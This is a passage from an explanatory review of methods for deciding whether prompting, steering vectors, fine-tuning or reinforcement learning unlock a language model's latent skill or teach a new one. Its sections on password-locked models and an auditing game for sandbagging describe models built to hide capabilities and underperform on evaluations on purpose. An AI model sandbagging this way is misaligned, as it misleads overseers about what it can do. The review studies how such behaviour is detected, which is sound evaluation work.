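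Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas the model normally avoids, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They combined 29 steering strengths with 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. The overall correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. It was 0.96 on a task with swapped sentiment labels, and 0.87 for traits the model already favoured.

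These correlations slightly overstate how well the formula works, because many of the values sit on a plateau near 100% and most of the left-out strengths were between strengths used in the fit. Still, four fitted numbers describe 725 averages for each persona very well.

In each test, the answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only favoured "yes" would leave the matching rate at 50%. To get above that, the model has to work out whether the persona would agree with each statement. A fixed shift in a prior over personas thus leads to answers that depend on the statement.

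### Where the formula is only approximate

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) also supports the log-odds form. It derives that, in a simplified language model, steering multiplies each word's probability by an exponential factor. The exponent is the steering strength times a log-odds score for that word.

Real models follow the rule less closely. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B on 36 sets of questions, and about a third of the answers moved in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. If steering added the same amount to the log odds for every input, no answer would have moved the wrong way.

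A vector can also shift several priors at once. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering towards sadness also affected a model's belief in anger. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) paired each behaviour equally often with A and B, and with "yes" and "no", in their training data. Some of their vectors still worked much better when the target answer was one particular letter or word. Subtracting a model's ordinary answer bias doesn't fix this, because the vector itself moves some answers further than others. Evaluators therefore need to check the gain separately for each answer position and wording.

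Bigelow and colleagues also report that very strong steering sent the answers back to chance, and that steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Calling any of this Bayesian is also open to objection. A Bayesian learner's forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction as it draws more data from them, but Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models break this requirement.

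The word "prior" is also partly an interpretation because, as with the criterion, extra evidence on every input would look the same. It is safer to read the formula as a good summary of average behaviour than as a description of what happens inside the network.

### When a prior hides a correct computation

A prior over answers can also lower a score. Training on ordinary text makes a model favour common strings of words, which helps unless the correct answer is uncommon. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better but was also less accurate on unlikely answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47%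 for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

In one example from *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 8B had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. It wrote out all seven letters correctly, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then answered "infield".

For example, using invented numbers, suppose the decoded letters favour "infidel" over "infield" by 20 to 1, but the model's prior favours "infield" by 50 to 1. Combined, these favour the wrong word by 2.5 to 1. If an intervention halves the prior on the log scale, to about 7 to 1, the model favours the right word by nearly 3 to 1, although the evidence has not changed. Without evidence from the letters, changing the prior could only have replaced one default answer with another.

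Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to weaken the prior on three tasks: counting identical letters, decoding shift ciphers, and joining the first letters of a list of words. One was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model with small added weight matrices, in all layers or just one.

| | Counting | Shift cipher | First letters |
|---|---|---|---|
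| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Best single layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction is the best evidence of a latent capability. It contains nothing about how to count or which number is right, yet it more than quadrupled accuracy on counting. The original model mostly gave round numbers and was never right for most other lengths. A new default number can't explain the improvement, because the lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 100, so any fixed answer would be right about 1% of the time. But the instruction made hardly any difference on the cipher.

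The fine-tuning results are larger but harder to interpret, since the models trained for 50 passes over 2,000 to 8,000 examples. No answer in the final test appeared in the training data, so the models couldn't succeed by learning to prefer those answers, but they could still have learned a general method. The models improved less at multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a requested number of letters, where the prior should matter little. That fits the idea that training mostly removed the prior's influence, but multiplication may also be harder to teach.

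In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to read the answers from the model's activations, but accuracy fell to almost zero on answers absent from the probes' training data. The evidence that the model had already computed the answers is therefore mostly behavioural.

To locate the prior, the researchers used a form of input removal, asking the model to guess the decoded word before showing it the coded text. They recorded the probability it gave each candidate, then compared the resulting ranking with the one implied by each layer's activations when the text was present. Most layers matched the prior on either nearly every question or hardly any. The researchers describe the successful fine-tuning as acting on layers that carry the prior, although they chose the single layer by its results.

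Simple steering did not work here. Removing a direction linked to common words raised counting accuracy to 19.8% but lowered first-letter accuracy to 6.7%. A vector meant to make the model rely more on its context lowered both accuracies. A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

### One vector, many answers

In an early experiment, a steering vector changed the method a model used. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, trained 32 steering vectors on Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, using a single arithmetic prompt. The prompt contained one solved problem with only its final answer, followed by a new problem: if a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7, what is a × b? The training did not use correct answers. It optimized each vector, at a fixed size, to change the activations in a later layer as much as possible.

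Seven of the 32 vectors made the model reason step by step. With one of them, accuracy on versions of the same problem with different numbers rose from 11% to 63%. On the training prompt, the model first wrote 80, the answer to the solved example, and then worked through the problem to get 99. On a problem with 8 + 2 and 9 + 1, it wrote out both sums and multiplied them to get 100.

The unsteered model scored only 11% partly because the prompt encouraged an immediate answer, and it would have scored higher with a better prompt. A reply was marked correct if it contained one of three phrases with the right product, even after a wrong first guess, but a correct number on its own didn't count, so some of the 52-point gain may come from changes in the form of the replies. But the vector could not have supplied the products, because it was the same for every problem and was trained on only one.

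Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to harder problems in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, using reinforcement learning to train one fixed vector per layer. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as training all its weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.6% to 73.8%, but part of that jump probably came from learning the format, because the reward required the answer in a box.

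The researchers conclude that the skill was latent, on the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the network already has. Their conclusion rests largely on that assumption, and the earlier result with Gemma's bias vector is a reason to doubt it.

The size of an intervention gives a firmer argument. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, enough to store about 20 three-digit answers, so nearly everything the model needed to solve the problems must have been in its original weights.

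### A constant intervention is not a constant output

An intervention is constant if it is the same for every input. An output is constant if the model gives the same mix of answers for every input, so that P(y|x) = P(y). A constant intervention does not necessarily produce a constant output. Let h(x) be the activations produced by a question x, v the steering vector, and F the rest of the network. The steered output is then F(h(x) + v). If F were linear, adding v would shift every output by the same amount, but F is nonlinear, so v can change how strongly the output depends on x.

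Even in a single artificial neuron, adding the same constant to the input for every question can let a blocked signal through. Suppose the neuron outputs max(0, h − 5), where h lies between 0 and 5 depending on the question. The output is then 0 for every question. Adding 5 to h makes the output equal to the original h, which differs from question to question.

When the vector is added at the last layer, no later layer can combine it with the question, so its effect is close to a fixed preference for certain words. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained such a vector on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its reply with "To". Simply adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy on six mathematics tests by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

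The first word was nearly always "To", but the final answers varied. Presumably "To" tends to open a worked solution, which the model then fills in from the problem. Habits such as writing code for mathematics problems can work in the same way. An evaluator should therefore check whether the scored answer stays constant, rather than the opening words or the style of reasoning.

A fixed intervention can have three quite different effects:

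| Effect of the intervention | What happens to the answers | What the controls show |
|---|---|---|
| It drowns out the input | Every input gets the same mix of answers | d′ is near 0, and the score survives input removal |
| It adds the same amount to the log odds of one answer | The model ranks the cases as before but says "yes" more often | The criterion moves, while the AUC stays the same |
| It makes the model use a better method | The model works out more answers from the input | The gain disappears when the input does |

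Evaluators should therefore judge a gain by how the answers depend on the input, whatever form the intervention took. If the gain disappears when the input is removed, the model is doing something useful with the input, even if a changed prior caused the gain.

To tell whether an intervention unlocked a skill or taught it, the evaluator also has to ask how much information about the task the intervention could have supplied. A general instruction or a vector trained without answers can supply little, whereas thousands of labelled examples can supply a lot.

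In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models with a handful of vectors for reasoning steps. This recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap to versions trained by reinforcement learning, even though they steered only about 5–12% of tokens. In two of the models, random vectors of the same size made accuracy worse than no steering, and choosing among the real vectors at random recovered only 20–28% of the gap. If steering were just a general push towards certain outputs, the results would not depend so much on which vector was used when.

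But the trained reasoning model chose which vectors to apply and when, so the combined system did not rely on the base model's abilities alone. The result supports the view that base models can carry out many of the steps, but it doesn't show whether they would use them at the right times on their own.

Sometimes the model lacks the skill that a vector would unlock. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a direction from a base model that made its reasoning-trained version backtrack, or return to an earlier step and try again. The direction did not have this effect on the base model, which had the internal pattern but did not use it to backtrack.

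### Isn't knowing the base rates a skill?

One could object that this rule discards real competence when a new prompt leads a model to use accurate base rates, because it subtracts all performance that remains when the input is removed. A good doctor knows which illnesses are common and makes better diagnoses by relying partly on that knowledge.

The objection is right about cases where the input leaves some doubt. Suppose a scan result is half as likely in patients with a disease as in patients without it. In a clinic where 80% of patients have the disease, the odds that a patient with this result has it are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1. In a clinic where 20% have it, the odds are ¼ × ½, or 1 to 8. The same result should lead to opposite diagnoses, and a doctor who ignored the base rate would do worse in both clinics. In a cipher, by contrast, the input settles the answer, so a preference for common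 words can only do harm.

But a skilled user of base rates changes the prior when the population changes, whereas a model with an amplified default applies the same bias everywhere. That bias helps only where it happens to fit, as with the bias toward red in the example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues.

An evaluator can test whether a model uses base rates by stating a rate, changing it, and checking whether the answers shift by the right amount. Models can respond to this kind of information, as they did when Laubrock told them what share of the texts came from an AI. If the answers track the stated rate, the model deserves credit for using base rates, but that is a separate skill. A model may know that most programs of a certain kind have a vulnerability and still be unable to find one.

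## Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

Fine-tuning is harder to interpret than prompting or steering because the training examples can supply a lot of new information. Researchers have therefore tested it on models to which they had given a hidden skill.

### Unlocking a planted skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* studies models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers made them by fine-tuning a strong model on good answers to problems with the password and a much weaker model's answers to the same problems without it. They could then use the password to measure the full skill, and test how much of it other methods recovered without the password.

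The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU. On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, but MMLU took a few hundred. This may be because a long answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise than the letter of a four-option answer, which carries at most two bits.

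One demonstration cannot contain the solutions to thousands of other problems, so the training must mostly have brought out what the model could already do. The skill also came back on problems the training did not cover. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas completely. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one usually unlocked the other.

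The researchers also fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong. The models became more accurate than Llama 7B, which they could not have done by copying it perfectly. But they often scored far lower than they did with the password, so a low score after training on poor demonstrations is weak evidence that a skill is missing.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers but doesn't need demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the task, so training found few correct answers to reward.

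*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on models of this kind. Fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the prompt) and prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer) worked reasonably well, especially together. Steering was not effective.

Which methods worked depended heavily on the task. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting recovered the skill even in models that the researchers had made harder to unlock. On programming problems, those models recovered the skill only with fine-tuning on the task or anti-refusal training, which trains a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. An evaluator who has tried only prompts should therefore be more cautious about ruling out a skill that requires long, open-ended answers.

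This ranking measures only how much of a hidden skill each method recovers. A method that taught the skill from scratch would also rank first. Researchers also need to test each method on models with no hidden skill, to find out how often it raises their scores anyway.

### What training does to harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on at least one test. A second team had to find those two without knowing how the models were made. It classified only one of the five correctly before it could train them, and two afterwards.

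Training recovered skills much better than these results suggest. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. One of them gained 35 points on a hacking test, but switching off its sandbagging raised its score by only 13. About 22 of the 35 points therefore came from something other than the planted skill. The training may have brought out further ability that the model did not normally show, or taught it something new.

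Gains on harmless models made it hard to tell which models were sandbagging. One harmless model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the second team wrongly kept suspecting it. A reference model that the team knew to be harmless also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. The team's other two mistakes were partly due to a lack of time. It never trained the third harmless model or tried a demonstration of the hacking test, and Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would probably have corrected both mistakes.

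A gain on a harmless model is a false alarm in a test for sandbagging, but it may still be correct evidence of a latent capability. For example, a single programming demonstration raised the reference model's score on the reasoning problems by 10 points, as much as a demonstration from the reasoning test itself did. This suggests that the gain had little to do with learning the test's content.

The method also made some gains look larger than they were. The second team trained on each demonstration many times and kept the version of the model that improved most on the test. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model's true accuracy stays at 50% during training. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, so the best of ten independent scores will average about 58%. The real effect would be smaller because successive versions of a model make many of the same mistakes. Evaluators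 should still choose the version on one set of questions and report its score on another.

The largest gains came in tic-tac-toe, where training on one game brought most models close to 100%. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the demonstrated moves without using the board. Varying the opponent's play, or hiding its moves as an input-removal control, should therefore show that the gain comes from a fixed sequence of answers.

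Unlike Hofstätter and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues also found that anti-refusal training did not improve the scores of either sandbagging model and lowered performance on most tests. They note that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests. Their experiment had only one team of investigators, and both sandbagging models came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so it cannot give a general error rate.

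### Measuring how much a model learned

If a model already has a skill, it should need little information from the training data to start using it. Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement, starting with the loss on each answer. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so a probability of 25% gives a loss of 2 bits, 50% gives 1 bit, and 93% gives about 0.1 bits.

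The prequential description length is the sum of the model's losses on the training examples, each measured just before the model trains on that example. Suppose Alice has the questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions and an identical copy of the model. Alice sends the answers one at a time, using a code based on the model's predictions, and both of them train their copies on each answer before she sends the next. Answers to which the model already assigns high probability need only a short code. The prequential description length is the total length of Alice's message, and by the end of it Bob has the same trained model as Alice.

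Some of those bits only cover uncertainty that remains after training. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

ℓ is the loss on example i, which has question xᵢ and answer yᵢ, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before training on that example. There are n training examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. If training makes several passes through the data, the sum includes only the first.

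Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits on a four-option test and finish at 0.1 bits. One has a latent skill and needs only three examples to start using it. The other has to learn the skill, and its loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples.

| | Model with a latent skill | Model that has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training examples | 2, 0.5, 0.2, then 0.1 each | Falls evenly from 2 to 0.1 |
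| Total over 1,000 examples | 102.4 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 1,000 × final test loss | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| EDL | 2.4 bits | 950 bits |

Comparing scores before and after training would show the same improvement in both models, even though one absorbed about 400 times as much information from the examples.

EDL also depends on the training method. If the first model learned ten times more slowly because of a lower learning rate, its EDL would be about 24 bits, even with the same latent skill. Comparisons are therefore meaningful only when the training method stays the same.

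### Random labels, decisive examples and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to explain what EDL counts. In one, the training labels are random and every answer is equally likely. With four possible answers, a model that starts with no preference has a loss of 2 bits on each new label. It also has a loss of 2 bits on test questions after training, so its EDL is zero on average. The model might memorise every training label, but EDL does not count this because it does not help the model with new questions.

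A single example can unlock a skill. Suppose a model can already follow any of eight rules and assigns each the same probability of being the right one. Only one rule gives the answer "yes" to a certain question, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the correct answer is "yes", the loss is 3 bits and only that rule remains. The model can then use it on every future question. It has learned which of its existing abilities to apply, which takes far less information than learning the ability itself.

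A yes/no answer usually can't reveal this much. If four of the eight rules gave "yes" and four gave "no", either answer would have a loss of 1 bit and leave four rules possible. One example is therefore enough only when it is unusually informative or the model has few alternatives to choose from.

Format learning can be misleading early in training. If every answer must begin with "The answer is", the model quickly learns to predict those words, whether or not it can predict the answer that follows. EDL per example may therefore jump at first, then fall, and rise again if the model begins to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

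### How elicitation and teaching scale

Measuring EDL on training sets of different sizes can provide more evidence than a single measurement. In the worked example, the model with the latent skill absorbs 2.4 bits in total whether it sees 10 examples or 1,000, so its EDL per example falls from 0.24 to 0.0024 bits.

When a model has to learn many separate things, EDL per example can rise at first. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task that consists of K concepts. Each example teaches one concept, chosen at random, and reduces the loss on later questions about it by Δ bits. The expected EDL per example is

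EDL/n = (KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts worth 2 bits each, EDL per example is 0.36 bits for a training set of 50, peaks at 0.60 bits for 179, and falls to 0.20 bits for 1,000. When the training set is small, most of what the model learns does not help on the test, because most test questions involve concepts it has not seen. When the set is very large, most examples repeat concepts from earlier ones.

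According to Donoway and colleagues, a companion study found both patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. EDL per unit of text fell steadily for elicitation, and rose before falling for teaching. When the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written in operator notation, learning the later task looked like elicitation and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers created the prior knowledge.

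*Bits That Count* uses the same measure and finds the same distinction across a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to reach similar performance.

The companion study also looked at LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01–0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. The lower threshold is hard to explain as a lack of storage. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 3.95 bits per parameter for full fine-tuning, so unless adapters can store far less, they should have plenty of room left at 0.1 bits. Donoway and colleagues say the reason for the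 thresholds is an open question, so it would be unwise to classify a new case by these numbers alone.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* also found that fine-tuning on examples stored 92% of the information in a set of two-digit secrets, while reinforcement learning stored none. A gain from reinforcement learning is therefore less likely to come from newly learned facts, although it may still come from learning a better way to solve problems.

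### Learning an answer pattern is cheap too

A low EDL does not prove that a model had a latent skill, because learning which answers are common also takes very little information. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 90% of the questions in both the training and test sets. A model that ignores the questions and guesses "yes" half the time can raise its score from 50% to 90% by learning to always say "yes".

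Learning how common each answer is takes only a few bits. The model's loss starts at 1 bit per question and falls to 0.47 bits once it has learned these frequencies. If it learns them by keeping a count of the answers so far, its expected EDL over 1,000 examples is about 4 bits. That is much closer to the 2.4 bits of the model with a latent skill than to the 950 bits of the model that had to learn one. The scaling pattern doesn't distinguish it from the model with a latent skill either, because EDL per example falls from about 0.02 bits with 100 examples to 0.004 with 1,000.

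Donoway and colleagues warn that EDL measures how much better a model predicts the answers, but not how it improves. In their random-label example, EDL is zero because all the answers are equally common and the model starts by giving them equal probability. If some answers are more common than others, or if the model starts with a bias that does not match their frequencies, it can learn something useful even from random labels.

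Fine-tuning can also make a model favour certain content even when the prompt is unrelated to it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic creates strong biases in a model's activations, which are visible even on the first few words of random text. Steering the model with the difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning made it write text similar to the fine-tuning data.

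Training very few parameters does not rule out this kind of change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits. That is too little to hold a large body of new knowledge, but more than enough for an answer format and a preference for common answers.

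A quick check is to compare the final test loss with the entropy of the answer key, which in this example is 0.47 bits. A model that ignores the questions cannot have an expected loss below that. If the loss after training is only 0.1 bits, the model must be using something in the input. A loss above 0.47 bits is harder to interpret, because a skilled model can still have a high loss if it is too confident in its mistakes.

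### Retraining on shuffled pairs

Open-ended tasks often have too many possible answers for an evaluator to estimate the entropy reliably. A more general control is to train a second copy of the original model in the same way on the same questions, but with the answers shuffled so that each question comes with the answer to a different one. The copy can still learn the format, the style and how common each answer is, but the examples contain no information about which answer belongs to which question.

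Dong and colleagues have already used shuffled labels to check whether their training on tool use carried over to other benchmarks, and the companion study used them to check EDL, which fell close to zero as expected. But an EDL close to zero bits does not rule out a large effect on accuracy. In the example above, 4 bits were enough to raise the score by 40 points. Evaluators should therefore compare the two copies' test scores as well as their EDL.

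Researchers should be able to use this control to separate prior amplification from a gain in skill, although this is an inference from the results above and these studies have not shown it. Suppose the original model scores 50%, the copy trained on real pairs scores 98%, and the copy trained on shuffled pairs scores 90%. Then only 8 of the 48 points gained require correctly matched examples. If both copies scored 90%, there would be no evidence that the model had learned anything from the match between questions and answers.

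Training on shuffled pairs might also unlock a latent skill, so the shuffled copy's gain does not necessarily come from a stronger prior. Similarly, fine-tuning the password-locked models on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. The evaluator can check by testing the shuffled copy with and without the questions. If the gain remains without them, the training probably strengthened a default prior. If the gain disappears, the model must be using the questions in a way that the shuffled examples could not have taught it, which is good evidence of a latent capability. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning with rewards that carry no information about which answers are correct.

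If only the copy trained on real pairs improves, the model may have unlocked a skill, learned a new one or found a shortcut. EDL can help distinguish the first two, but a simple shortcut such as "choose the longest option" may also take only a few bits to learn. The model needs correctly matched examples to learn this rule and part of the input to apply it. To detect it, an evaluator would still need to remove the question and leave only the options.

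Shuffling can distort the comparison, because long training on answers that don't match the questions will push a model towards ignoring its input and may damage skills it already had. Suppose a model scores 60% before training, and one copy rises to 80% with real pairs while the other falls to 50% with shuffled ones. The copies differ by 30 points, but the real gain is only 20. Evaluators should therefore report the original score too, and track both copies throughout training, not just at the end.

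A single demonstration can't be shuffled, but the evaluator could instead pair the problem with a correct solution to a different problem. If the score rises just as much, the model probably needed only an example of the right format or approach.

### Do locked skills resemble natural ones?

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* lists several reasons why natural latent skills may be harder to unlock than planted ones. A password lock can be a simple rule that switches between two ways of answering, whereas a natural skill may depend on the context in more complicated ways. Researchers usually trained the locked models to perform the hidden skill well, so that skill may have been unusually easy to bring out. A natural skill might appear so rarely that reinforcement learning never gets a correct answer to reward.

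A toy experiment in the same paper suggests that the timing of the lock matters. The researchers trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers, and locked half of the 32 functions. Some models learned the functions first and received the lock later through fine-tuning. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent. They still needed only a few, but a lock added at the end may make elicitation look easier than it is.

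A locked model also has a known prompt that brings out the skill. The paper says that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt can produce it, which excludes prompts that effectively supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French words like a professional, but could not include a French–English dictionary. For a natural skill, such a prompt may be unknown or may not exist. In the cipher results of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuning brought almost perfect accuracy but a prompt hardly helped. The final score alone does not show how much of that skill the model had before fine-tuning.

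EDL could help in such cases because researchers can calculate it from the losses recorded during training and a final test. It could also help show whether the trained bias vector taught Gemma to detect injected concepts. But fine-tuning may both elicit a skill and teach it. In the example with 100 concepts worth 2 bits each, a model that knows none of them will absorb about 200 bits once it has seen enough examples, while one that already knows 80 will absorb about 40. Training would bring out the 80 concepts the second model knows and teach it the other 20. Evaluators should expect many natural skills to be partly latent and partly missing in this way.

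## Why can random rewards raise mathematics scores?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this training, compares each reward r with the others for the same problem:

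A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes each token (a word or part of a word) in the solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with a coin toss. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Random rewards raised its score by the 21.4 points mentioned in the first section, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers and 24.1 for rewarding only wrong ones. The model still gained 15 to 20 points when each solution had just a 0.1% chance of a reward. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

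*Checking the Checkers* describes a theory in which learning depends on J, the chance that a correct answer earns a reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. For random rewards J is zero, so the theory predicts that the model will drift in no consistent direction and gives no reason to expect higher scores. If a model reliably improves anyway, something other than the rewards must be giving the drift a direction.

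Researchers have suggested three reasons why random rewards can raise mathematics scores: a quirk of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing habits, the model's memorization of test problems, and the strength of the starting model. More than one may contribute.

### A habit of writing code

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. In one solution, the model wrote a program to calculate the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), wrote 10.816653826391969 as the program's output, and correctly gave the distance as 3√13. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, while solutions without code were right 28% of the time. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

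More frequent use of code can account for about half of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, the rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 59.5%, which is about 10 of the 21.4 points. The rest must have come from more accurate solutions.

Shao and colleagues also tested the habit without any training, by making models start every solution with a sentence that proposed using Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points to 64.4%. It had scored 60.9% when it used code unprompted, so its accuracy with code wasn't merely a result of using code on easier problems. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%.

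Code explains only part of the improvement. The researchers repeated the training but gave no reward to solutions containing Python. Rewarding any solution with an answer in a box, right or wrong, then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, but less on harder tests. Changes in the model's other habits, such as repeating itself less, may also have improved its score.

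### How clipping could strengthen a habit

GRPO uses each batch of solutions for several small updates. To keep the model from changing too much at once, it uses clipping, which compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the solution. Training stops raising the probability of a token in an above-average solution once it has risen by more than 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a below-average solution once it has fallen by more than 20%.

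With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability would cancel out on average without clipping. Clipping blocks the upward pushes when the probability is above the upper limit and the downward pushes when it is below the lower limit. On average, training therefore pushes tokens back towards the range between the limits.

That range is wider for tokens that were more likely to begin with. A token with a probability of 2% has limits of 1.6% and 2.4%, and a small random change can take it past either one. At 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the token never reaches its upper limit, but training still pushes it back up if it falls below 68%. Over many updates, probability should shift from unlikely tokens to likely ones. A model that usually writes code would do so even more often, which would raise its score only if its code tends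 to lead to correct answers.

To test this, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off. The average probability of the model's tokens stopped rising, and random rewards no longer produced a consistent gain over 650 training steps. But some runs without clipping still reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues presented clipping as a hypothesis in the 2025 version of their paper and as the explanation in a 2026 revision.

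Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and got nearly the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping made the model's choices more predictable, as the theory implies, and training without clipping made them less predictable, but accuracy could rise in either case. The gain therefore doesn't require the model to concentrate on likely outputs.

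Their other argument is weaker. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But with random rewards, the rest of the signal averages out to zero, while even a small correction can add up over hundreds of steps if it is always in the same direction.

### A memorised test

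In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data included MATH-500, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue the text. A model that can reproduce the missing text word for word was almost certainly trained on the problem.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest | Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest |
|---|---|---|
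| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The marking was lenient, since an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the text. Still, the model did slightly better on these incomplete problems than on complete ones at the start of the random-reward experiment. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, it correctly answered only 2% of the shortened problems.

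This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but not that random rewards work by helping it recall what it memorised. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's abilities.

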